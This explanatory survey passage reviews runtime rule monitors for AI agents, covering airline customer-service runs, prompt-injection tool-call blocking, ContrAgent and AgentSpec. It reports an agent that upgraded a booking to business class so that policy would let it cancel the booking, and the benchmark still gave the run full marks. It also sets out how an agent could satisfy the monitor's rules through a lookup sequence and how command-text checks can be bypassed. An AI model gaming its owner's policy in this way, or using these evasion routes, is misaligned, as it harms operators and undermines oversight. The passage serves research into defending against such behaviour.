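An agent can follow every rule and still do something its owner would not want. In one airline run without a monitor, a customer asked to cancel two bookings. The airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded one of the two to business class and then cancelled it. He, Desai and colleagues classify this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the bookings ended up cancelled.

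Their monitor would have stopped that run, because the agent never checked whether the passenger had flown. But their published eligibility rule requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class, not that the customer originally booked it. An agent could satisfy both of their cancellation rules by upgrading the booking, looking it up again and checking whether the passenger had flown.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models and blocked any tool call whose target came from such text and was not a legitimate target for the task. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. They took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real system would not have. Of the attacks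 that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and the other 18% used only legitimate arguments.

Missing rules are a bigger problem than inaccurate readings. Of the 5,435 recorded runs that broke a customer-service policy, the ContrAgent rules caught 75.1%. Correcting every error in the most important reading would have raised this to only 75.4%. For the perception networks in cars and aircraft, by contrast, the main difficulty was that the monitor had no access to the true state.

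Translating rules from ordinary language into formulas introduces further errors. He, Desai and colleagues had a language model draft the formulas and then checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each group of tasks. They still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of the rules were too broad, such as one that banned a robot from pouring anything, including water on a houseplant. Others were too narrow, such as one for protecting configuration files that covered only the files named in the examples. One driving rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which is too late for a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, because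 it needs more than eight metres to stop.

All of these methods are weaker when a tool can do almost anything. The effect of `cancel` is known in advance, but many agents also have a tool that runs code they have written, and that code can do anything the computer allows. AgentSpec's rules for such code check its text for signs of danger, such as a command that deletes files or a web address that is not on an approved list. An agent could delete the same files with a command that the rule's author didn't think of.
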